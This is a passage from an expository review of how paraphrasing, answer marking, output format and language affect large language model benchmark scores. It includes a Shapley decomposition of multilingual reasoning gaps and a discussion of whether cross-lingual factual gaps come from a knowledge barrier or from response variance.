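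Some of the synonyms are poor enough to raise doubt about whether the models are at fault. In the paper's own example, the correct option in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is the name of his theory, "Hierarchy of needs". The reworded version calls it "Ladder of necessities" and changes another option from "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing", which might make a psychology student hesitate too. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewordings, and the MMLU losses are about what a moderate number of spoiled questions would produce. If one question in six became a pure guess among four options and the rest were unaffected, a model would lose a sixth of the difference between its original score and 25%. GPT-OSS-120B, which originally scored 86.1%, would lose 10.2 points by this rule, and it lost 9.7. Gemma 3 4B would lose 5.4 points, and it lost 5.7. Some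 models, such as GPT-5 nano, lost more than the rule predicts. The predicted losses would be the same if the questions were fine and the models had to guess on one in six of them, so only human readers could tell which explanation is right.

SQuAD offers some evidence, because the researchers did not allow any change to the answer in the passage. Under that rule, synonyms did little more harm than new sentence structures. The loss on SQuAD also depends on how answers are scored. Averaged over the paper's results for each model, synonyms lowered scores by 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, but by 1.8 on a measure that gives credit for similar meaning.

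Larger models lost more than smaller ones on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in score) but less on the other two tests. As on MuBench, the weakest models' scores could not fall much. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7% on MMLU, where guessing would get about 25%.

Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards for complex tasks brittle. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 nano fell from 8th to 12th place when words were replaced with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th when sentences were restructured. But a rank correlation of 0.87 across 23 models means that only about 16 of the 253 pairs of models swapped places. Many models were nearly tied on the original questions, and each answered each version only once, so some of these swaps would probably happen even if the same version were run twice.

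### How much comes from the marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote 12 templates that varied the instructions, the layout of the options and the way of asking for a reply, but not the question itself. Hua and colleagues scored the models' answers once with conventional methods and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

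On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the conventional method picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Scored this way, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma wrote out its answers and the judge marked them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge wasn't needed on MATH, where the conventional method used algebra software to recognize equivalent answers and gave equally stable rankings.

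The wording of the answer options similarly affects scores based on probabilities. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* proposes scoring several paraphrases of each option and keeping the most probable one. This reduced the measured gaps between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and by 0.3 to 1.2 on HellaSwag.

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions in 12 templates each, and the people largely agreed with the judge. Only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, in all 12 templates, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, only 52% did. These changes on individual questions don't show up in average accuracy when gains and losses cancel out.

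*Flaw or Artifact?* and *Same Meaning, Different Scores* therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around a question and found that average scores stayed steady. Kostić and colleagues reworded the question and the answer options and found that scores fell, though the reworded questions may not have been equivalent to the originals. A model that judges answers also needs instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts and found no feature of their wording, such as length or choice of verbs, that reliably made different judges agree more.

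### When a lost format is a real failure

Strict marking causes trouble because models don't always reply in the requested form. Liu and Meng tested for this in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (2026) by giving five compact models from 2025 a set of 150 requests and five rewordings of each. When the original asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the rewordings in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies to those rewordings contained the correct label anywhere, and about 78% gave none of the possible answers.

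A model judge could credit a correct answer that is buried in a paragraph or worded differently, but not a reply that never answers the question. If most of the 78% are such replies, better marking would not remove the effect the way it did for Hua and colleagues. Much depends on whether a rewording still asked for a bare label. "What do you make of this review?" is not equivalent to "Reply only with *positive* or *negative*", because a paragraph is a sensible answer to the first.

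An answer in the wrong format is a real failure when the request clearly asked for the format and the user needs it. A person can use "The answer is B" just as well as "B", even if a test accepts only "B". But a program that requires a fixed structure may stop working without it, and an agent that writes a malformed command can't use its tool.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs. Three paraphrases of the instructions kept the requirement for JSON with exactly the same fields. The table gives the percentage of replies from which a program could extract valid JSON, for five of the models.

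| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 8B | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 |

Llama and Qwen mostly chose the same category whatever the wording, often in over 90% of cases, even when their JSON was invalid. A test that marked only the category would have missed the problem. Maiti and Chowdhury ran each prompt three times, and random variation can't explain a difference of 80 points over 12,000 replies. The limit of 150 tokens per reply may have contributed, since a model that starts with a friendly introduction can reach the limit before finishing the JSON. Hermes 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, produced valid JSON over 98% of the time with every wording, so the weakness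 probably depends more on how a model is fine-tuned than on its size.

More recent models still give replies that a strict marking program can't parse. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B usually answered directly without the box the prompt required, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes copied the placeholder from the instructions. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition based on linguistics puzzles, reports that a better program for extracting answers raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. If strict marking can lower a strong model's score by 14 points without any rewording, a rewording that slightly changes the reply format could cause a similar drop even when the model's answers stay the same.

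Exact matching can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently. Replacing free text with a list of options avoids this but can make the task easier. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, made this change to 11 questions where exact matching had rejected correct answers. The scores of all 28 models rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points, but the data don't show how much of the rise came from fairer marking and how much from seeing the options.

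Asking for a format can also lower accuracy itself. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared detailed prose instructions with a requirement to use JSON on hard mathematics problems. Averaged over three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.3 points with JSON, but a smaller Claude Haiku model lost 28.2 and GPT-4o mini lost 19.3. Rewording a prompt in a way that adds or removes a format requirement therefore changes the task for a small model, even if the question stays the same.

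### Worst cases and repeated runs

Studies that count a question as solved only if the model gets every wording right report much larger effects. Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, the newest from 2025, on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard. They used about 20 rewordings per problem and had a model check that each still had the original answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording and 38.2% in every wording.

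As with pass^k, rare failures add up. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 4.5% chance of making a correct answer wrong, only 40% of correct answers would stay correct across all 20, which is close to Phi-4's result. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while the reverse is often true of weak models. This mostly follows from the models' starting scores, since a model at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

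Across all models and tests, adding extra whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones. Rewriting the problem in a more narrative style did so for 27.9%, laying it out like a computer program for 41.2%, and splitting it into a series of smaller questions for 48.9%. Broadly the same changes did the most damage in all eight models. Thakur and colleagues ran each wording once, at temperature zero, and did not measure how often an identical prompt gives a different result. The whitespace figure is the closest substitute for that measurement, because extra whitespace hardly changes the request. The narrative style turned about 16 more correct answers in every 100 into wrong ones than whitespace did.

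The figure for smaller questions is harder to trust. In the published example, a problem about the thickness of four books, the printed part of the rewording contains only questions and none of the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which was correct if the full version also left out the measurements. Thakur and colleagues had no people check the rewordings or the marking. When they used other models for the rewording and marking, the share of problems that a model lost in at least one wording fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%. Qwen3-8B also scored only 48.0% on GSM8K in this study, but 88.0% on very similar English problems in the tests by Ojewale and colleagues, so this study's set-up probably lowered its score.

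*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the number of questions that models answered the same way in every wording fell with each added paraphrase, up to five. It would also fall with each repeat of a single prompt if a model's answers vary at all between runs. Yang and colleagues compare the change they are testing with baseline paraphrases that alter about the same number of tokens. They also use two other baselines, placing an irrelevant sentence before the prompt and sampling the unchanged prompt repeatedly. Only repeated sampling can separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation, and few studies of rewording include it.

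In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) removed two other sources of doubt by having people check all five paraphrases of each of their 200 opinion questions and by limiting the models' replies to "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most consistent answers, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less consistent. This fits the idea that newer models are less sensitive to wording, although five models are too few to show why.

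### New numbers and instructions in six languages

To build CL-GSM Symbolic, Ojewale and colleagues translated the 100 templates of *GSM-Symbolic* from English into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Yoruba, had native speakers check the translations, and filled each template with 50 sets of values. For CL-IFEval, they translated 371 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as to avoid commas or write at least 300 words. They tested six open models, the newest of which is Qwen3-8B, from 2025. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results, next to figures for MGSM, an older test with fixed mathematics problems.

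| Language | MGSM | CL-GSM Symbolic | CL-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.1 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| French | 56.9 | 58.9 | 49.5 |
| Spanish | 61.8 | 62.5 | 45.2 |
| Arabic | – | 53.8 | 40.8 |
| Hindi | – | 45.9 | 39.2 |
| Yoruba | – | 8.5 | 17.6 |

The paper's abstract reports drops of 24%, 17% and 18% from MGSM to CL-GSM Symbolic in English, French and Spanish, but its results don't support these figures. The average fell by about one point in English and rose slightly in French and Spanish. Individual models' scores moved in both directions. In English, Aya 23 35B fell from 66.8% to 56.0%, and Gemma 2 9B rose from 66.4% to 77.0%. These changes may not come from the new numbers in the problems, because the two tests also use different problems and give different amounts of worked examples. The abstract also reports a drop of 15% to 24% from Belebele to CL-IFEval, but this compares a reading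 test with a test of following instructions, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewording.

The gaps between languages are at least partly real for these small models. On CL-GSM Symbolic, the average in Yoruba is about 60 points below English, far more than a few bad translations could cause. The French scores are less certain. On MGSM, which required a strict match, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 90.0% in English and 71.6% in French, a surprisingly large gap for a strong model on school arithmetic. Some of that gap may come from replies in a form the marking program didn't expect.

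The same doubt applies to CL-IFEval. Qwen3-8B followed the instructions in 87.6% of English prompts but only 61.5% of French and 56.6% of Spanish ones, although its scores in the three languages differed by less than 5 points on a translated MMLU. According to the guide for the native speakers, only the text of the prompt differs from English, so the checking program's settings, such as a required closing phrase, may have stayed in English. If they did, a model that correctly ended its reply with the translated phrase would fail. In Yoruba, no model passed any of the prompts about how a reply must start or end.

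## Helping the model at one stage: where reasoning in other languages breaks

The small models that averaged 8.5% on mathematics problems in Yoruba may have misread the problems, reasoned badly or failed to state an answer they had already found. Researchers can distinguish these failures by helping a model at one stage and measuring how much the gap between languages shrinks.

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, used this method on models that write a reasoning trace, and divided the work into three stages. The model first works out what the question means, usually by putting it into English at the start of the trace. It then reasons, again mostly in English, and finally writes its answer in the language of the question. Qwen3-1.7B failed at the first stage with a Korean problem about a candle that melts by 2 centimeters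 every hour. Its arithmetic was correct, but it read "hour" as "minute", so it converted the four hours of burning into 240 minutes and calculated 480 centimeters instead of 8.

### PolyMath

Most of the test problems came from *PolyMath*, a benchmark by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). It has 500 problems in each of 18 languages, 125 at each of four levels. The lowest level has word problems from MGSM, and the medium level has exam questions and easier competition problems. The high level has problems from harder competitions such as the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. The top level has problems from olympiads and research mathematics. Kang and colleagues used the first three levels and added science questions from MMLU-ProX-Lite.

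GPT-4o drafted the translations and people corrected them, except at the easiest level, where Wang and colleagues reused existing translations in most languages. On the three harder levels, the people checking the drafts found content errors in at most 1.6% of the French ones but in 15% to 20% of the Swahili ones. GPT-4o's Swahili translations in MuBench may contain similar errors, although mathematical terms are harder to translate than everyday language.

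### Dividing the gap into three parts

To help with understanding, Kang and colleagues began the trace with "I understand the question as:", followed by the correct English version from the benchmark, and let the model continue. To help with answering, they took the answer from the trace instead of the final response, so a mistake in the last stage could not lower the score. They had no comparable way to repair the reasoning.

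Let S(0) be the model's accuracy in a given language without help, S(U) its accuracy with the translation, S(T) with the answer taken from the trace, and S(UT) with both. S(max) is its unaided accuracy in its best language, usually English. The gap and its parts are then:

gap = S(max) − S(0)

understanding = ½ × [(S(U) − S(0)) + (S(UT) − S(T))]

answering = ½ × [(S(T) − S(0)) + (S(UT) − S(U))]

reasoning = gap − understanding − answering

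The second and third formulas each average the gain from one kind of help over two cases, with and without the other kind. This is a Shapley decomposition, a method for dividing a joint effect among its causes without deciding which cause comes first. If either result is negative, it counts as zero.

On the easiest level of PolyMath, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English. In Swahili it scored 29.3% unaided, 88.0% with the translation, 31.7% with the answer taken from the trace and 90.1% with both. This gives:

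gap = 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2

understanding = ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55

answering = ½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25

reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

So understanding accounts for about 87% of the gap. The added sentence doesn't seem to help by itself, because repeating an English question this way slightly lowered the English score, to 95.2%. Three other phrasings of the sentence led to the same overall conclusion.

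A correct English version could also make up for a badly translated test question, and the formulas would then count a fault in the test as an error by the model. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 translated the Swahili text into English, and Qwen3-4B scored 85.3% with those translations. The Swahili questions must therefore have contained nearly all the information needed to solve them.

### Other models and languages

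The next table applies the formulas to the paper's Swahili results for five models, again on the easiest level. The first two columns are percentages and the rest are points. Because of rounding, the parts do not always add up exactly.

| Model | English | Swahili | Gap | Understanding | Answering | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 82.9 | 65.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 67.2 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
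| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 35.0 | 32.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 21.9 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 78.7 | 17.3 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 6.9 |

Understanding accounts for the largest part of the gap for every model, but that part shrinks quickly as the Qwen3 models get larger. For gpt-oss-20b, it is only a little over half of the gap. Answering matters mainly for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. Once that model had the translation, taking the answer from the trace raised its score by another 12 points.

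The translation also raised Qwen3-4B's scores in Telugu (from 69.9% to 87.7%) and Bengali (from 83.2% to 94.4%), but hardly changed its score in Spanish, which was already 93.9%. Kang and colleagues' combined figure gives more weight to languages with larger gaps. Swahili and Telugu make up about 60% of Qwen3-4B's total gap at this level, so the finding that understanding dominates rests largely on those two languages.

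The formulas give a different result for German. Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% unaided and 89.6% with the translation, so the formulas attribute 6.7 points of the 8.5-point gap to reasoning. Errors in the German questions, which are still in the prompt, are a more plausible cause, because there is no obvious reason why a model that has a correct English version and reasons in English would reason worse when the original is in German. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, used a revised MGSM with corrected translations. Their version of Qwen3-8B, trained further only on English data, scored 95.9% on it in German. The standard Qwen3-8B scored 88.5% on PolyMath's German problems. The models and the exact questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

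Qwen3-4B also did better on medium problems in Swahili (45.6%) than on the easiest ones (29.3%), although in English it did much worse on the medium problems. The medium problems contain far more formulas, which are the same in every language. Wang and colleagues calculate that ordinary language makes up 97% of the text in the easiest problems but 44% in the medium ones. A model that can do mathematics but is poor at interpreting Swahili would show this pattern.

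Kang and colleagues also compared reasoning with translation ability. They had the five models translate general texts into English and used GPT-4.1 to score the translations. For each model and language, they divided accuracy on the easiest level by accuracy in the model's best language. Across ten languages, this ratio correlated with translation quality at 0.951. Both could depend on how much text in each language a model saw in training, so the correlation doesn't prove that poor translation causes the errors. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) reports a similar relation in Korean for two models with about 3 billion parameters, on cybersecurity and medical questions.

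The part assigned to reasoning is the least certain. If neither of the other parts is negative, it equals S(max) − S(UT), the gap that remains after both kinds of help, so it can include the effects of faulty questions and marking errors as well as poor reasoning. The part assigned to understanding may also be too broad, because a clear English version could make answers vary less between attempts, as the response-variance explanation would predict.

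The experiments cover only mathematics and science, and only open models with up to 20 billion parameters, so they can't show why a much stronger model such as Claude Fable 5.2 still loses 1.5% of its score in Yoruba. Outside researchers would find it hard to repeat the translation experiment on such a model, because it requires writing into the model's reasoning trace, which providers of closed models generally don't allow.

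### Detecting misunderstandings

A program that could detect when a model has misread a question could supply a translation only in those cases. Kang and colleagues counted a question as misunderstood if the model got it wrong unaided but right with the translation. They left out questions it got wrong both times. The answers were randomly sampled, so some of these labels must reflect run-to-run variation.

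They measured each detector by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of misunderstood questions the detector flags and the share of understood questions it doesn't flag. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the easiest level of PolyMath.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B asked whether it understood | 61.6 |
| Random guess based on the error rate in each language | 66.2 |
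| GPT-4.1-mini reading the trace | 71.7 |
| Average probability of the tokens in the trace | 77.8 |
| Text classifier trained on questions and traces | 85.2 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal state | 85.5 |

Knowing the language of the question was more useful than asking the model. The two trained detectors did best, but they were less reliable for gpt-oss-20b. No detector exceeded 64% on that model's answers to the science questions.

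Kang and colleagues then built a procedure called selective translation. After the model writes its trace, the small network predicts whether the model understood the question. If not, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English and the model starts again with the translation in its trace. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy in ten languages rose from 81.1% to 88.0%, although the procedure translated only about 20% of the questions. Translating all of them gave 89.4%. When the network used only the first 2,048 tokens of the trace, accuracy was still 87.6%.

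Three quarters of the 6.9-point gain came from Swahili, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 81.3%. The procedure translated 86% of the Swahili questions, so translating all of them would have had much the same effect. For gpt-oss-20b, selective translation raised the average by less than a point on PolyMath and not at all on the science questions.

In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) also found that the detector requested unnecessary translations. With Qwen3-8B on the high level of PolyMath, it did so for 63.5% of the problems that were already in English. The detector was probably reacting to signs that a problem was hard for the model, which look much like signs that the model had misread it.

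Their own method, LUAR, trains the model to call a translator while it reasons. For each training question, they sampled four attempts with an English translation and four without. They counted translation as useful if it raised the share of correct attempts by at least 50 percentage points. In training, the reward for a correct answer was slightly higher if the model had made a useful call and slightly lower if it had made an unnecessary one. The trained model rarely called the translator for high-resource languages but often did for Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training data for this task.

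Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 8.4 points higher with LUAR than with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and earns rewards for correct answers. Only the LUAR model could use GPT-4.1 as a translator during the test, so the difference includes the benefit of the translations. Kang and Kim also found that models often express doubt in their reasoning about what a question means but then give a confident final answer, so a user who sees only the answer isn't warned of the doubt.

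### Reasoning in English or in the language of the question

In the experiments so far, the models mostly reasoned in English. A user in Nairobi may prefer a reasoning trace in Swahili that they can check. Researchers can usually get one by instructing the model to use Swahili and starting the trace with a Swahili phrase, but this tends to lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that models usually did worse on PolyMath when they had to reason in the language of the question, and better when they had to reason in English.

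*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language, using open models such as Qwen3-32B on MGSM and on difficult science questions from GPQA. Reasoning in English generally led to more correct answers. Its advantage was larger for low-resource languages, and much larger on GPQA than on MGSM.

But to reason in English, the model must translate the question, and it can mistranslate. Saji and colleagues had GPT-4o mini examine the wrong answers that QwQ-32B, another open model from 2025, gave after reasoning in English. On MGSM, the judge attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to a translation error, and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA, the figures were 44% and 33%. These are shares of wrong answers only, so reasoning in English could still be more accurate overall. They are also rough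 estimates, since human readers agreed with the judge on only 77% of 150 examples. Saji and colleagues did not ask the judge whether the model would have solved the problem in the original language, where it might have misread the same sentence.

The paper's main example shows how hard these errors can be to classify. A man has three pen pals, who each send him two letters a week, and he writes back just as often. The letters are five pages long, and each page takes him six minutes to write. When the model reasoned in Hindi, it correctly concluded that he writes six letters a week and spends three hours on them. When it reasoned in English, it took the sentence to mean two letters in total and answered two hours. But in the Hindi question, the word for "each" comes directly before the word for "week", so the sentence can also mean that the pen pals send two letters in total every week. This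 ambiguity may have come from the translation of the test question.

In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning trace. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems in English and nine other languages. When the models reasoned in English, they scored about as well on Chinese and French questions as on English ones. Even the largest model scored clearly lower on questions in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili, which fits the finding that small models have trouble reading low-resource languages.

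When the reasoning trace also had to be in the language of the question, the largest model's accuracy fell by another 28.8 points on average. It did not beat the 7B model working entirely in English in any of the nine languages. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues, who attribute only a small part of the gap to reasoning, because their models were free to reason in English. Their method did not test the separate skill of writing a long argument in a language such as Telugu.

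The loss depends on the task. On MMLU-ProX, the gap was much smaller than on AIME, and the 32B model did better when it reasoned in Chinese or French than in English. Barua and colleagues attribute this to trace length, since English traces averaged about 3,000 tokens on MMLU-ProX and 11,000 on AIME. The two tests also differ in subject and answer format, so length may not be the whole explanation.

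### What training in the target language changes

Models may reason poorly in Telugu because they have rarely seen long reasoning traces in Telugu. To test this, Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English traces into each of the nine languages. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on each translated set and compared these copies with others trained on English traces. The table gives average accuracy across the nine languages (eight for MMLU-ProX) when the models had to reason in the language of the question.

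| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in English | 33.4 | 8.0 | 24.3 |
| 20,000 in English | 62.6 | 16.2 | 43.8 |
| 1,000 in the target language | 78.3 | 20.8 | 45.5 |

On average, training on 1,000 translated traces worked better than training on 20,000 English ones. Low-resource languages gained the most. In Telugu, accuracy on MMLU-ProX was 34.0% after training on the translated traces and 15.5% after the English set. French did 6.7 points better with the English set.

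The scoring rule exaggerates the benefit of translated traces, because it counted an answer as wrong if the model did not stay in the required language. On AIME, the models trained on 1,000 English traces left the required language in about 22% of their responses, while those trained on translated traces almost always stayed in it. The translated traces also didn't make up for the advantage of reasoning in English. When the model trained on 20,000 English traces was allowed to reason in English about questions in the other languages, it scored 90.4% on MATH-500 and 40.1% on AIME.

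Lasbordes and colleagues used far more data, about 10 billion tokens of questions, traces and answers per language. For each of French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same kinds of questions and answers, one with traces in that language and one with English traces. Reasoning in the language of the question instead of English lowered the average over five tests by only 1.9 to 3.5 points, which fits evidence from the models' layers that much of the processing used for reasoning is shared across languages. But on AIME, the loss was 5 to 7 points in the high-resource languages and 12 in Swahili.

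Learning to read Swahili made a much larger difference than the language of the trace. A version trained only on English data averaged 38.0% on the Swahili tests. The version trained on Swahili questions and answers with English traces scored 70.5%, and the one with Swahili traces scored 67.0%.

Lasbordes and colleagues then changed only the language of the question. The model trained on Swahili traces, which kept reasoning in Swahili, scored 72.4% on English questions and 67.0% on Swahili ones, even though this training had included no English. The difference was 3.7 points for the Chinese model and about 1.4 for the French, German and Spanish ones. Translation errors may explain some of it, since a model rather than human translators produced the Swahili version of at least the programming test.

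## Asking many times: is the knowledge missing or the answer unsteady?

Unlike a mathematics problem, a factual question doesn't contain everything needed to answer it. A model can understand the question "Who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films?" and still not recall the answer. This happens more often when the question is in a different language (the target language) from the one in which the model learned the fact (the source language), and researchers disagree about why. Some think there is a barrier between languages, so the model can't reach the fact from the target language and has to guess. Others think the model reaches the fact but with less confidence, so its answers vary more around the right one, which is called higher response variance. Developers may have to change how they train models if there is a barrier, but if the answers are only unsteady, asking several times and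 taking the most common answer should close much of the gap.

### Facts found in only one language

Training text repeats famous facts in many languages, so a correct answer in both German and Hindi doesn't show that knowledge passed from one to the other. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt. Gemini wrote a question from each article, and people checked the questions and their translations. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. A model may still have learned some of the facts in another language from other websites.

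Overall success on ECLeKTic is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. The transfer score is the same share, but only among questions the model gets right in the source language. GPT-4o, from 2024, had an overall success of 38.8% and a transfer score of 67.0%. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts most easily between languages with the same script, even between Indonesian and the unrelated European languages. Script made little difference on Global-MMLU, but ECLeKTic's questions are about obscure people and places, whose names often keep their spelling within a script.

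Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Its overall success was 34.5% with no hint, 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, and 47.4% when the prompt also gave the article's title. Given the article's text in the source language, it reached 94.3%. The model could therefore read the questions and answer them in the target language, and its main difficulty was recall. Naming the source language adds no information about the answer, so the model must have stored some of the facts it had failed to recall.

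Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that a low transfer score doesn't prove there is a barrier. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly is the same in every language, and these chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. This model has no language barrier, but it will repeat only two thirds of its correct source-language answers in the target language, because some of them were lucky. That would give it almost exactly GPT-4o's transfer score.

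To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues ask each question ten times per language and measure how the success rate in the target languages rises with the rate in the source language. On ECLeKTic, gpt-oss-120b had a higher transfer score than gpt-oss-20b (61% against 53.5%) because it knew more. By the corrected measure, both models succeeded about 82% as often in the target languages as in the source language.

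### The case for a barrier

The best-known argument for a barrier comes from Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They tested 15 models, the strongest being GPT-4. The six models they examined in most detail translated well between English and French, German, Spanish and Italian, so they clearly knew the languages. Chua and colleagues then mixed these five languages within single MMLU questions, putting the question and each answer option in a randomly chosen language. A model is unlikely to have seen such mixtures in training, so to answer, it has to connect knowledge across languages. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%.

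Part of this drop comes from the unusual format. Models did worst when only the correct option was in another language, and did better than on the all-English version when only a wrong option was in another language. They seem to avoid an option that stands out, whether or not it is correct. Five worked examples in the same mixed format raised GPT-4's score to 77.7%. The examples may have helped with the subject as well as the format, but they can't have supplied most of the missing facts.

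Chua and colleagues have better evidence, because they trained models on new facts in English only. Some of these facts were about 200 invented authors, so no model could have read about them in another language. Training improved the English answers, but the models still did worse when asked in the other four languages. The size of this gap is uncertain because the score counted words shared with the English reference answer, so a correct reply in French would have scored low.

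*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all Persian text about the tested entities from a model's training data. The model's transfer score from English to Persian was 39.9%, so some of its English knowledge was available in Persian, but most was not.

Current models also recall some facts more easily in the local language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected over 220,000 questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and used GPT-5.5 to translate them into English. The table gives percent accuracy on questions whose answer is the same everywhere, such as those about physical laws, and on questions about local knowledge that appears mainly in local sources.

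| Model | Universal, original language | Universal, English | Local, original language | Local, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |

Translating the questions into English lowered every score, but lowered scores on local questions by 5 to 6 points more. Some of that difference may come from local terms that are hard to translate. Romanou and colleagues call facts that a model misses in both languages "knowledge-dark", but a model that misses a question twice might still get it right on a later attempt.

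### Answers that scatter around the right one

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that most of the gap comes from unsteady answers. Their main example is a question from the Hindi part of ECLeKTic about when the Indian organization Kreeda Bharti was established. The answer is 1992, which Gemini 2.5 Flash gets right in Hindi but often gets wrong in Hebrew. Its answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years, whereas a model that didn't recognize the name at all might guess any year in history.

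In their model of these errors, every possible answer k has a score z(k), and the probability of giving that answer is

p(k) = exp(α × z(k)) / (sum of exp(α × z(j)) over all possible answers j).

The scale α determines how strongly the model favors answers with high scores. If the scores are the same in both languages but α is smaller in the target language, the most likely answer stays the same and the others become more likely. Piratla and colleagues call this unbiased error. If a different answer has the highest score in the target language, the error is biased.

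Asking a model the same question many times can show whether it lacks the knowledge or its answers are unsteady. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time in Hindi and 50% of the time in Hebrew, where its other answers are spread over many wrong ones. A single Hindi answer and a single Hebrew answer then match about 45% of the time, but with enough samples the most common answer is the same in both languages. Now suppose that in Hebrew the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Single answers match about 27% of the time, but with enough samples the most common answers differ. Taking the most common answer from more samples increases agreement if the errors are scattered (unbiased) and reduces it if they favor one wrong answer (biased).

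Setting the temperature to zero takes less computation than asking many times, but it doesn't necessarily give the model's most likely answer. At that setting the model always chooses the most likely next token, and each token affects the ones after it. Gemini answered 1986 every time when the temperature was zero.

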